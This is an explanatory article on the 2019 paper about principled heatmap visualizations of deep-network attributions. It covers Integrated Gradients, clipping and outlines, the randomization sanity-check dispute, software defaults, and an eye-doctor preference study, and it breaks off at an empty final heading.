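# Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions (2019), by Mukund Sundararajan and co-authors

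## What does an attribution heatmap show, and what does the usual one hide?

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019) is a workshop paper on how to draw explanations of a neural network's predictions about images. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly, Rory Sayres and Amir Najmi of Google wrote it with Shawn Xu of Verily Life Sciences, a medical research company that shares Google's parent. It appeared in the workshop proceedings of that year's ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces.

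An image-recognition network takes in the brightness values of a photograph's pixels and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A user cannot tell from the score which parts of the photograph produced it. Attribution methods give every pixel a signed number, its attribution, that measures how much the pixel raised or lowered the score for one chosen label. Attributions for text are easy to present, because a sentence has perhaps a dozen words and a designer can print a number beside each. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million attributions, so software displays them as a second picture, a heatmap, where color or brightness represents the size of each number.

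Sundararajan and colleagues treat the heatmap as one part of a longer process. The network takes an image and outputs a prediction, the attribution method computes a number for each pixel, a visualization step draws the numbers, and a person interprets the drawing and makes a decision. That person may be a developer looking for faults in a model or a doctor checking a diagnosis. Both see only the drawing and not the numbers, so an error in the drawing affects the decision even if the attribution method is sound.

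By the authors' count there are at least three reasons why an explanation may be hard to understand. The model may reach its prediction by a different route from the one a person would take. The attribution method may distort what the model did. Or the picture may distort the attributions. The authors treat only the distortion in the picture. They take the model and the attributions as given and change nothing but the drawing, for which they propose four principles and a small test with eye doctors. (The test recorded which pictures the doctors preferred, and did not measure whether they read them correctly.)

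### Where the numbers come from

Most of the paper's pictures use Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Qiqi Yan. They could not think of an experimental check of attributions that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they started from properties that any sound method ought to have.

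The simplest candidate for an attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. It fails when the score is already close to its maximum. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a blog post about the method, gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "fireboat" (a boat that pumps water onto fires) with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value and adding up the results gives only 0.000046, which leaves almost all of the score unaccounted for. The total is so small because the score is flat when the photograph is near full brightness. As the picture brightens from black, the score jumps early and levels off once the pixels reach about a fifth of their real brightness.

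Integrated Gradients collects gradients along that whole path. It starts from a baseline, usually an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual image, and adds up the gradients on the way. For pixel *i*:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the image, *x′* is the baseline, *F* is the network's score for the chosen label, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The factor in front of the integral is the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline, so a pixel that is black in both gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network.

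The attributions also have a fixed total:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The pixel attributions sum to the difference between the network's prediction for the image and its prediction for the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, a typical object-recognition network's prediction is near zero, so the attributions in effect divide the image's prediction among its pixels. We can therefore ask how much of that total a viewer can see in any heatmap.

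### A few bright pixels

The obvious way to draw attributions is to give the largest one full brightness (255 on the usual 8-bit scale) and scale the rest in proportion, with positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The authors call this a naive visualization. A pixel with twice the attribution gets twice the brightness value, which makes the image seem faithful, but the authors acknowledge that people don't perceive brightness linearly, so the proportion is only approximate to a viewer.

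Sundararajan and his co-authors tried this on the fireboat photograph, drawing only the positive attributions. The heatmap highlighted the water jets on the left, while the jets on the right and the structure of the boat stayed dark. Drawing only the 500 pixels with the largest attributions gave nearly the same picture, though those pixels hold just 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. The rest was in the first heatmap but too dim to see, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that the network had relied on the left-hand jets and little else.

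If three pixels have attributions of 25, 5 and 1, proportional scaling gives them brightness values of 255, 51 and 10. The first is bright, the second is dim but visible, and the third looks black. An image with one pixel at 25, ten at 5 and two hundred at 1 has a total attribution of 275. The two hundred faint pixels hold 200 of that, nearly three quarters, but the viewer sees only the other eleven pixels.

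The ratio of 25 to 1 comes from the fireboat image. The authors ranked its pixels with positive attribution from largest to smallest and went down the list until they had covered 75% of the total. The last pixel they needed had about one twenty-fifth of the maximum attribution, so it is too faint to see in a naive visualization.

The fireboat is not unusual. Across 63 images, a heatmap would have to make about 150,000 of a million pixels visible to show 80% of the attribution. The naive visualization shows roughly 500, or 300 times too few. Attributions do cluster, since 15% of the pixels hold 80% of the total, but much less tightly than the picture suggests. The same long tail appeared with two other methods: Gradient x Image, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Guided Backpropagation, which sends the signal back through the network layer by layer and discards negative values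 as it goes. Since these methods work quite differently, the tail is probably not specific to Integrated Gradients. Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions acknowledges that a change in how people train networks or compute attributions might shorten the tail, but leaves that to future work.

Scaling attributions by their maximum causes the problem, because one extreme pixel then sets the brightness of all the others. To fix this, the paper proposes clipping the largest values before scaling.

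### Lost signs and lost totals

Besides the problem with brightness, a heatmap can hide the sign of each attribution. A designer who wants to show "importance" may color each pixel only by the size of its attribution, so that evidence for a label and evidence against it look alike. The blog post's pictures did this by adding up the absolute values for red, green and blue. By 2019 Sundararajan and colleagues, with a particular dispute in mind, were calling this practice dangerous because it can make the heatmaps of two very different networks look the same.

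*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain, tests whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. This makes the network's predictions worthless. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot have explained anything the network had learned. They reported that the attributions of random and trained networks were similar, both to the eye and by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They guessed that the heatmaps mostly reflected low-level features such as edges, to which even an untrained network responds.

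Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied that for Integrated Gradients the finding came from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo's team took absolute values before comparing attributions, and they included pixels whose attribution is zero by construction. The second choice matters a lot on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, because nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels get zero attribution for every network, trained or random, so the two rankings agree on most of their entries. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate above 0.8 when half their entries are zeros in the same positions.

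Sundararajan and Taly reran the comparison on 50 MNIST images:

| How they compared the attributions | Correlation once the weights were random |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute values, all pixels | near 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are nonzero in the image | about 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0 |

The middle row stops at 0.4 because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's summed gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With random weights the gradients are effectively noise, but both networks' attributions still contain the same image as a factor. Sundararajan and Taly checked this by correlating pairs of "image times noise" lists and got an average correlation of 0.424. The method itself therefore produces the floor, and the choice of analysis only reveals it. An unsigned heatmap from Integrated Gradients will show traces of the photograph whatever the network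 has learned.

The pictures did change when positive and negative attributions were drawn in separate colors. As the network's weights became random, the attributions for parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative, and those that had followed whole pen strokes broke into fragments.

Even these pictures left something out. The software had stretched each one separately, setting its smallest value to 0 and its largest to 255. Divide every attribution by a thousand and a picture made this way does not change at all. Yet the total carries information, because it equals the prediction at the image minus the prediction at the baseline. As the weights became random, the score for the original label collapsed and the total went toward zero with it. Sundararajan and Taly printed the totals under the pictures, where a reader could watch them shrink while the colors stayed as vivid as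 before. (A total near zero can also come from large positive and negative attributions that cancel, so it does not prove that each attribution shrank.)

Sundararajan and his co-authors kept their claim narrow. They had examined one method on one dataset, and they did not show that attribution methods are trustworthy, only that Adebayo's team had not shown them to be untrustworthy. They also wrote that understanding how viewers interpret the difference between random and real attributions required more work.

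Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues answered that October with a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Its numbers support the earlier reply, since with signs kept, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But they maintained their position on the pictures. In their heatmaps of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognizable after they had randomized several blocks of the network. Guided Backpropagation did worst. Its heatmaps hardly changed under any amount of randomization and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. As for the lost totals, Adebayo and colleagues argued that such properties would not affect how people perceive the pictures, but neither team tested this with viewers.

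Later researchers kept the idea behind the randomization test but trusted its results less. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the test. An MNIST picture contains a single object, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, and both heatmaps may be right. When they trained a network on pairs of photographs where only one object determined the label (such as an espresso next to a baboon), Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks.

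Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agreed with the point about signs and added two objections. Noisy attribution methods score well on the test merely because two noisy heatmaps don't resemble each other. And randomized upper layers still receive strong responses from the intact lower layers, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. They would use the test only as a pass-or-fail check, never to rank methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two corrected versions of the test, one of which averages out the noise before comparing heatmaps. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still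 includes a rank correlation of absolute attribution values.

Binder and colleagues distinguish scaling attributions for display from scaling them to compare networks, two purposes that the usual heatmap doesn't separate. Dividing by the maximum fits the values into a bounded range of visible colors, but it doesn't preserve a quantity that can be compared across networks. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports a fall in attribution magnitude that a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would not have shown. When the randomization check was applied to Aurora, a weather-forecasting network, the overall magnitude of the attributions fell almost to zero once the randomization reached the input layers.

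## What are the four principles, and how do they change the picture?

Sundararajan and colleagues judge a heatmap by four principles. Graphical Integrity means that what a viewer sees is proportional to the underlying numbers. Coverage means that a large share of the important features is visible. Morphological Clarity means that highlighted features have a clear form and little visual noise, and Layer Separation means that the viewer can see both the attributions and the original image. Coverage is the authors' own idea, and they took the other three from earlier work on visualization and computer vision, including books by the statistician Edward Tufte. A change that improves a heatmap by one principle often makes it worse by another.

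### Proportion and sign

The naive visualization's linear scaling is an attempt at Graphical Integrity. But the brightness a viewer perceives depends on the screen and the eye as well as the pixel's value. The authors assume a calibrated display and cite the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in the 1950s modeled perceived brightness as a power of the light's physical intensity. With an exponent of one third, a common estimate, doubling the light makes a patch look only about 26% brighter. The surrounding pixels may also change how bright a patch looks, so perceived brightness can't be made exactly proportional to attribution.

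The principle also applies to signs, so the authors show positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. They scale the two colors separately, so the strongest negative attribution gets full brightness even if it is a tenth the size of the strongest positive one. Viewers can therefore use brightness to compare attributions of the same color, but not to compare greens with reds, a side effect the authors don't discuss.

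Sundararajan and co-authors would not always show negative attributions, which are drawn in red. In their experience, negative attributions often sit right beside positive ones as part of the same feature, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. These red pixels add clutter and little information. Occasionally a whole feature is negative, which means it counted against the predicted label, and the viewer should see it. In the fireboat photograph, all the negative attributions were redundant.

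Designers can't easily know in advance which sort an image will contain, so the authors advise them to show experts both colors at first and drop the red if it proves mostly redundant. That seems sensible, but once the red is off, nobody will notice the rare later image in which a whole feature counted against the label.

### Clipping

To improve Coverage, where the naive visualization fails, a designer has to shrink the range of the attributions. There are several ways to do this, and the authors choose what they consider the simplest. They pick a threshold, lower every attribution above it to the threshold, and then scale as before. Here is what happens to attributions of 25, 5 and 1 with a threshold of 5:

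| Attribution | Brightness without clipping | Attribution after clipping | Brightness after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 255 | 5 | 255 |
| 5 | 51 | 5 | 255 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 51 |

The faintest pixel is now visible. The other two look identical, although one contributed five times as much. Below the threshold, brightness stays proportional to attribution.

For the fireboat image, the authors clipped attributions at the 99th percentile. Before clipping, the largest attribution was 25 times the smallest one needed to show 75% of the total. Clipping reduced that ratio to 5 and raised the smallest pixel's brightness from about 10 to about 50. By their account, this sacrificed Graphical Integrity for the top 1% of pixels but made 75% of the attribution visible.

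That 75% depends on two assumptions. The authors treat a brightness of 10 as indistinguishable from black and a brightness of 50 as visible, but they report no test of where visibility begins. They also count pixels, though the principle concerns features such as a jet of water. They would have preferred to count features, but pixels are easier to analyze. A viewer may recognize a whole jet from a few of its pixels, so the pixel count may exaggerate how much a naive heatmap hides.

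The paper's medical example shows why the hidden part can matter. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-level scale using fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye). A panel of retina specialists found a severe form of the disease in one such image, and a network predicted the same grade. The naive heatmap missed many of the microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and hemorrhages, especially at the lower right. It only faintly marked a possible abnormality of the small vessels, a sign that helps doctors recognize severe cases. The clipped heatmap highlighted all of these.

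For this image, the authors clipped attributions at the 95th percentile and also applied a lower threshold at the 30th. In the caption, they write that they raised the weakest attributions to the threshold value, but in their account of the experiment, they write that they set them to zero. A designer who wants to remove noise would set them to zero, which turns the weakest parts of the heatmap dark. Raising them to the threshold would give those parts a uniform tint, however faint.

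### Closing, opening and what they erase

Clipping makes stray pixels more visible along with useful ones, so a clipped heatmap can look speckled. To improve Morphological Clarity, the authors apply two standard image-processing operations. The first, closing, expands the highlighted regions slightly and then shrinks them, which fills small holes. The second, opening, shrinks the regions and then expands them, which removes specks too small to survive the shrinking. Because closing comes first, several specks that lie close together can merge into one patch and survive the opening, which would otherwise delete them.

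Both operations make the picture differ from the attributions, since closing highlights pixels that had little or no attribution and opening removes pixels that had some. The authors admit that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise to a person, in which case a tidier picture misrepresents the model. Size is also a poor guide to importance in medicine, where a speck on a retinal heatmap may mark a microaneurysm. The authors recommend making the cleanup a separate control so that users can compare the picture with and without it.

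### Keeping the photograph visible

Viewers often want to inspect the photograph, either to check what the attributions highlight or to form their own opinion. If the photograph and the attributions are shown side by side, viewers have to match positions by eye. The authors' colored pictures instead show the attributions on top of a grayscale copy of the photograph. The grayscale keeps the green and red from clashing with the photograph's colors, but viewers lose those colors, and the overlay covers some of the detail. An interactive program could let viewers click to switch between the overlay and the original photograph.

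For a still picture, the authors propose an outline version, which they make in five steps:

1. Turn the attributions into a mask by setting every nonzero value to 1.
2. Group the pixels of the mask that touch one another into regions, known as connected components.
3. Add up the original attributions inside each region and rank the regions by the result.
4. Keep the top *N* regions.
5. Draw only the borders of those regions over the photograph.

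The first step makes the outlines depend heavily on the lower threshold, because any pixel still above zero joins a region. The paper describes the last step as subtracting an opening of each region, but opening barely changes a solid region, so the subtraction would leave almost no border. The authors probably meant erosion, which shrinks a region by a pixel or so, so that subtracting the shrunken region from the original leaves a rim.

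Outlines mostly fail to satisfy Graphical Integrity. Every border looks the same, even when one region has ten times the attribution of its neighbor, so a viewer can see which regions the network relied on but not how much it relied on each.

### Labels, clutter and confirmation bias

Even a well-drawn heatmap needs a caption, because viewers cannot otherwise tell which label's score it explains. The authors therefore want the picture to include the label and its score, and to make clear whether the colors distinguish positive from negative attributions. One of their examples, a picture of an indigo bunting, also lists the visualization settings. This is a good habit because the same attributions will produce different pictures under different settings.

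Sundararajan and colleagues also care about tidiness because a cluttered picture may lead people to ignore the explanation altogether, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley call disuse in their 1997 article on automation. A designer can make the opposite error by highlighting only the features that experts already consider important. The picture then seems to confirm the expert's view even where the network relied on other features, which encourages confirmation bias. Sundararajan and colleagues class this as misuse. They argue that both errors lower the combined accuracy of the person and the model.

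The authors' clipped retinal heatmap highlights a notch in the image that has nothing to do with diabetic retinopathy. They suggest that some makes of camera may have supplied more of certain kinds of case, so the network learned to treat the notch as a clue. A designer might be tempted to remove the highlight, and a doctor could reasonably call the notch irrelevant, but a developer needs to see it because it points to a fault in the training data. The authors did not measure how much clutter causes disuse or how much tidying causes bias, so a designer cannot use their argument to decide how much to remove.

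### Percentiles of what?

To reproduce the clipped pictures, readers need to know how the percentiles are calculated. The paper refers to the top 1% of pixels, which implies the ordinary meaning, where pixels are ranked by attribution and the highest 1% are capped. Nain (2020), in *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a tutorial for the programming library Keras, uses "percentile" for a different calculation. Nain's code sorts the attributions from largest to smallest, adds them up until the sum reaches 1% of the total attribution, and uses the last value added as the threshold.

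The difference shows in the earlier image with one pixel at 25, ten at 5 and two hundred at 1, which add up to 275. The top 1% of its 211 pixels is about two pixels, so the ordinary 99th percentile is 5, and clipping there raises the two hundred faint pixels from a brightness of 10 to 51. Under Nain's rule, the running total only has to reach 1% of 275, or 2.75, and the first pixel already exceeds that, so the threshold is 25 and clipping changes nothing.

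In a large image the two rules are much further apart. Take a million pixels in which, as before, the top 500 hold 7.7% of the attribution and the top 150,000 hold 80%:

| Setting | If percentiles count pixels | If percentiles count attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper threshold at 99 | caps 10,000 pixels | caps at most 65 pixels |
| Upper threshold at 95 | caps 50,000 pixels | caps at most 325 pixels |
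| Lower threshold at 30 | darkens 300,000 pixels | darkens more than 850,000 pixels |

The clipped pictures that the eye doctors saw used thresholds of 95 and 30, so the two readings describe very different pictures.

Some evidence suggests that the authors set thresholds by counting attribution rather than pixels. If a lower threshold at 30 counted pixels, 70% of the image would remain above zero, and an outline around those pixels would enclose most of the photograph. *Integrated Gradients*, a public code repository by Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta, Sundararajan, Taly, Xu and colleagues, includes a separate library for drawing attributions, and Nain's tutorial links to this repository as the original implementation. Another program, *visualization.py*, sets its thresholds with the same running sum as the tutorial and has the same defaults of 99.9 and 70 for its scaling function. The two programmers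 probably took the rule and the numbers from a common source, and the authors' library is the obvious candidate. If so, the paper's remark about the top 1% of pixels is a slip. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and a reader with only the paper would conclude that the thresholds count pixels.

Nain's code shows attributions above the upper threshold at full brightness, as the paper describes, but it distorts the values between the thresholds whenever the lower threshold is above zero. It gives the lower threshold zero brightness and the upper one full brightness, and scales linearly between them. With thresholds of 1 and 5, attributions of 2 and 4 get a quarter and three quarters of full brightness, so the second has three times the brightness value of the first although it is only twice as large.

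The outlines differ from the paper's too. Nain's code turns the attributions into a mask of ones and zeros before it adds up each region, so it ranks regions by area. A region of 20 pixels with attributions of 5 each has a total attribution of 100, while a region of 60 pixels with attributions of 1 each has a total of 60. The paper's procedure ranks the smaller region first, but Nain's code ranks the larger one first. Because Nain's code keeps at most three regions, it can leave out a small region with strong attributions.

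### Settings in current software

Google's Vertex Explainable AI, a commercial service, offers most of these choices. According to Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, the service draws outlines by default but can draw individual pixels instead. Users can set lower and upper clipping percentiles, show positive attributions, negative ones or both, and choose how the original image appears underneath. The sample settings for Integrated Gradients clip at the 70th and 99.9th percentiles, the same as the defaults in Nain's scaling function. Google does not credit the 2019 paper there, so the match at most suggests a connection. For XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, Google recommends starting without clipping because a color gradient already separates strong regions from weak ones.

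According to Google's guide, the service excludes attributions above the upper percentile from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this would remove the strongest evidence from the picture, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues keep it at full brightness. Google Cloud says the upper and lower percentile settings are meant to filter out noise and make strong attributions easier to see, so the service more likely caps the highest values than removes them, but the wording is ambiguous. A user could check by lowering the upper percentile to 50 and seeing whether the strongest regions vanish.

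The defaults also matter, since many users will never change them. Google Cloud's reference page for programmers, *Class ExplanationMetadata.InputMetadata.Visualization (1.48.0)*, lists them as positive attributions only, clipping at 62 and 99.9, and an overlay setting of "none". If "none" means that the photograph does not appear, the default outlines lose the advantage for which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed them. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* also warns that the outlines "are not ranked and may span across objects", so a viewer shouldn't assume that each outline marks one object or that two outlined regions mattered equally.

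By default, Captum, Meta's open-source library for computing and drawing attributions, clips the largest attributions that together make up 2% of the total. It sets them to the maximum and scales the rest by the smallest of them. This is the same running-sum rule, and with the fireboat's proportions it would cap at most 130 pixels. But Captum's default heatmap shows absolute values, a practice that Sundararajan and colleagues called dangerous. It also leaves out the photograph, the title and the color scale. Users can change these defaults, for example by overlaying a red and green heatmap on a grayscale copy of the image.

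Captum's scaling also hides the overall size of the attributions. As a partial safeguard, Captum displays a warning that the result may be misleading when the value used for scaling is below 0.00001. Dividing by such a small number can turn negligible attributions into vivid colors.

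## Which pictures did eye doctors prefer?

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their pictures with five board-certified ophthalmologists in two experiments. One compared naive heatmaps with clipped ones on 87 fundus images, and the other compared clipped heatmaps with outline versions on 51. In the first experiment, the doctors preferred the naive heatmaps about twice as often as the clipped ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for Coverage.

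Two of the five doctors assessed each image independently. Each doctor first graded the plain photograph on the standard clinical scale, which runs from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative (the stage at which abnormal new blood vessels grow), or marked it as ungradable. They then saw two drawings side by side, in random order, and chose the one that "better supports your evaluation". They could give reasons, for example that a drawing missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones. They could also note that the drawings had changed their diagnosis, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

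The best feature of the study's design is that both drawings in a pair came from the same attributions, so a doctor who preferred one must have been responding to how it was drawn.

### Missed features and irrelevant ones

| Comparison | Images | Doctors preferred | Missed important features more often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive against clipped | 87 | Naive, about 2 to 1 | Naive |
| Clipped against outline | 51 | Outline, about 2 to 1 | Outline |

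The authors describe the results with two terms from medical testing. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The authors say a picture lacks sensitivity if it misses important features and lacks specificity if it highlights irrelevant ones. The naive heatmaps tended to lack sensitivity, and the clipped ones tended to lack specificity. The analogy is loose because the authors counted how often doctors complained about a picture, not how many lesions it showed. A heatmap that missed one hemorrhage out of twenty could receive the same complaint as one that missed fifteen.

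In both comparisons, the doctors preferred the picture that missed more features, but missed features were also the main reason they sometimes rejected it. Most of their choices for clipping came in cases where the naive heatmap had left something out. They rejected the outline version in 36 trials and cited a missed feature in 31 of them. They seem to have wanted little highlighting, as long as it included the essentials. The authors had instead measured Coverage by how much of the total attribution a picture showed.

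The authors think the outlines missed features because the cleanup step removes small specks, which is plausible given the size of the lesions. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* that a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less in an image of 299 by 299 pixels, and about seven pixels at 779 by 779. The 2016 network that Sundararajan and colleagues cite as their model uses the smaller input size. Even an opening with a square of three by three pixels deletes any isolated patch that cannot contain the square, so a patch of seven pixels would disappear.

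*SketchXplain* (2026) found a similar mix of preference and complaint in a study of skin images. Participants trying to diagnose melanoma found line drawings more helpful than heatmaps. However, one kind of line drawing often misled them because it marked places imprecisely, and one participant noticed that it left out a part of the lesion that looked bad in the photograph. These drawings were sketches of the lesion rather than borders around attributions, so they are only partly comparable to the outline version.

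### The showcase image

The trial also included the retinal image that the authors use to argue for clipping. Both doctors who assessed it chose the clipped heatmap and said the naive one missed the most important features or showed them too faintly.

This result was not typical. If a third of all judgments favored clipping and the two doctors chose independently, both would choose the clipped heatmap on about one in nine of the 87 images, or roughly 10. With the most agreement those totals allow, both would choose it on 29. The paper reports the overall result openly, but a reader who remembers only the example will think the doctors usually preferred clipping.

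The eye in the example also had advanced disease. Sundararajan and colleagues call it severe in their text and proliferative, one grade worse, in a caption. An eye like that has lesions in many places, so an extra highlight has a good chance of landing on one. A healthy eye has no lesions, so every extra highlight will look irrelevant to a doctor. Clipping may therefore help with severe cases and hurt with healthy ones, and a single overall ratio would not show this. Healthy eyes are common in screening. In the set that Krause and colleagues used to validate their network, 1,478 of 1,813 gradable images showed no retinopathy. Sundararajan and colleagues don't report the mix of grades in their trial or the preferences for each grade.

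### Was the clipping too aggressive?

The authors conclude that their thresholds probably revealed too much. They suggest tuning the amount of clipping or giving users a slider to adjust it. The doctors' complaints about irrelevant highlights fit this explanation, and the trial did clip harder than the fireboat example, at the 95th percentile instead of the 99th. But the authors tried only one clipped setting, so they can't show that doctors would have preferred a milder one to the naive heatmap.

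The clipped heatmaps had both an upper threshold and a lower one, at the 30th percentile, while the naive ones had neither. A designer who wants fewer irrelevant highlights could therefore relax the upper threshold or raise the lower one. Without clipping, the earlier attributions of 25, 5 and 1 have brightness values of 255, 51 and 10. With an upper threshold of 5 and everything below 2 set to zero, the values are 255, 255 and 0. The weakest pixel looks black either way, but the middle one stays at full brightness only with the second approach. We can't tell from the trial which picture doctors would prefer.

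Google Cloud's sample settings of 70 and 99.9 remove more at the bottom and clip less at the top than the trial's settings did, which is the direction the doctors' complaints suggest. Google Cloud doesn't mention the trial, so this isn't confirmation. Its guide recommends adjusting the thresholds when a picture is too noisy, and it shows examples labeled "Highly predictive only", "Moderately predictive" and "Almost all", much like three positions on a slider. However, the person who configures the model chooses among them, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the person reading the picture to choose.

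With a slider, a doctor who has already graded the photograph could adjust the highlights until they match that grade. The authors warn about this confirmation bias elsewhere. The trial had no slider, so it didn't test whether doctors would use one well. Software could at least start every case at the same setting and record any changes.

Another possible explanation for the complaints is that the network really relied on regions the doctors considered irrelevant. In that case, the clipped heatmap showed those regions correctly, and milder clipping would please doctors by hiding regions the network used.

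### Preference as a stand-in for truth

Sundararajan and colleagues had no independent standard for a good picture, so they treated the doctors' preference as the ground truth. They acknowledge that measuring how accurately doctors grade with each picture would be better, but they left that outside the scope of the paper. Such a test needs a different design, such as the one in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, where six ophthalmologists graded images with and without AI support.

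The wording of the question makes the problem worse. Doctors had just committed to a grade when they chose the picture that better supported *their* evaluation. A picture that drew attention to a lesion they had overlooked might be more useful, but it would not support that evaluation.

The authors tried to guard against this by choosing a task in which they believed doctors could readily identify all the relevant signs of disease. Krause and colleagues give reason to doubt that doctors can. They compared three U.S. board-certified ophthalmologists with a panel of three retina specialists, who discussed each disputed image until they agreed. Each ophthalmologist detected only 75% to 76% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy that the panel found. Even the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the panel's on 193 images, and missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of these (36%).

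If the doctors in the preference trial made similar mistakes, they would have dismissed some highlights of real lesions as irrelevant. These complaints would have counted mainly against the clipped heatmaps, which highlighted more. The trial's images may have been easier to read, but the authors give no evidence that they were.

### Five doctors, many judgments

With two doctors per image, the trial should have produced 174 judgments comparing naive with clipped heatmaps and 102 comparing clipped heatmaps with outlines. Five doctors made all of these judgments, about 35 each in the larger experiment, and a doctor who dislikes clutter in one image will probably dislike it in others. The authors nevertheless treat each judgment as independent when they calculate their error bars.

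This matters for how certain the result is. If 174 independent judgments split two to one, the 95% margin of error on the winning share of 67% is about 7 percentage points. Suppose instead that judgments by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

$$1 + (35 - 1) \times 0.1 = 4.4$$

and the margin grows to about 15 points. With a correlation of 0.2 it is nearly 20 points, wide enough to include an even split. The authors don't give results for each doctor, so readers can't estimate the true correlation. An overall ratio of two to one could mean that all five doctors leaned mildly toward the naive heatmap, or that three nearly always chose it and the other two usually didn't.

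Because the doctors had little time, the authors didn't ask them to compare naive heatmaps with outlines. The doctors preferred each to the clipped version by a similar margin, though the two comparisons used different numbers of images. These results don't show whether doctors would prefer naive heatmaps or outlines.

We also can't tell exactly what the doctors liked about outlines. The authors credit Morphological Clarity, but an outline also uncovers the photograph (Layer Separation) and removes differences in brightness between regions. Any of these changes might have mattered. The trial also used only one disease and one set of thresholds, and the authors expect the best balance to depend strongly on the task.

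### When a highlight looks irrelevant

A doctor who calls a highlight irrelevant may have found a fault in how the heatmap was drawn. Clipping brightens weak attributions, so a region that barely affected the score can look important. The authors explain most of the trial's complaints this way. They consider the notch in the showcase image, however, to be a fault in the network that the clipped heatmap usefully exposed. Yet a doctor who complained about the notch would have ticked the same box as one who complained about noise, so the complaint would have counted against the clipped heatmap.

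The notch comes from the camera. Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019), a copy of a widely used collection of fundus images, describes it as a square, triangle or circle on the side of the image. According to that description, a notch means the photograph is not inverted. The notch could also help a network recognize the type of camera, which is the shortcut Sundararajan and co-authors suspect.

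Other researchers consider this kind of shortcut a real danger. *CauDR* (2023) describes how a network trained on images from some cameras may give a healthy eye a moderate grade because another camera produces stronger colors. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, tested a retinal AI model on 12 disease classification tasks and found that the effect of the camera on performance varied widely between tasks. Neither sharper images nor a different classifier consistently removed this effect. Sundararajan and co-authors' guess about the notch is therefore plausible, but they don't report the obvious check of painting over the notch to see whether the score changes.

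Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) found a close parallel in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*. Most of their test images from an Indian eye clinic had spots in the same places, apparently from dust or smudges on the camera lens. Their Integrated Gradients heatmaps highlighted one such spot in the example images for every grade except mild. They suspect that the spots caused grading errors, as the network graded only about half of these images correctly. The network had trained on a different collection, so it probably hadn't learned to associate this spot with a particular camera. It may have treated the spot as a lesion, a mistake people also make. Krause and colleagues attributed 20% of the disagreements between the ophthalmologists and the panel to confusion over artifacts.

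Even when a heatmap highlights an artifact, a viewer may not realize that the network relied on it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people had to judge whether a network had relied on an artifact. They did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients, but another attribution method, Grad-CAM, helped them.

Finally, the highlight may mark a real sign that doctors don't know about, a possibility Sundararajan and colleagues mention. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that distinguished male from female eyes, although clinicians know of no distinct differences between them. Its accuracy was 86.5% on images from the collection it was developed on and 78.6% on images from a specialist eye hospital. The network did much worse when disease affected the fovea,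 the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, which suggests that it relied partly on that area. A doctor who saw the fovea highlighted in a healthy eye might well call the highlight irrelevant. *Insights into Systemic Disease through Retinal Imaging-Based Oculomics* recommends treating such findings as hypotheses and testing them on a separate set of images, because a search through enough data will also turn up meaningless patterns.

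## Does presentation change how correctly people read attributions?

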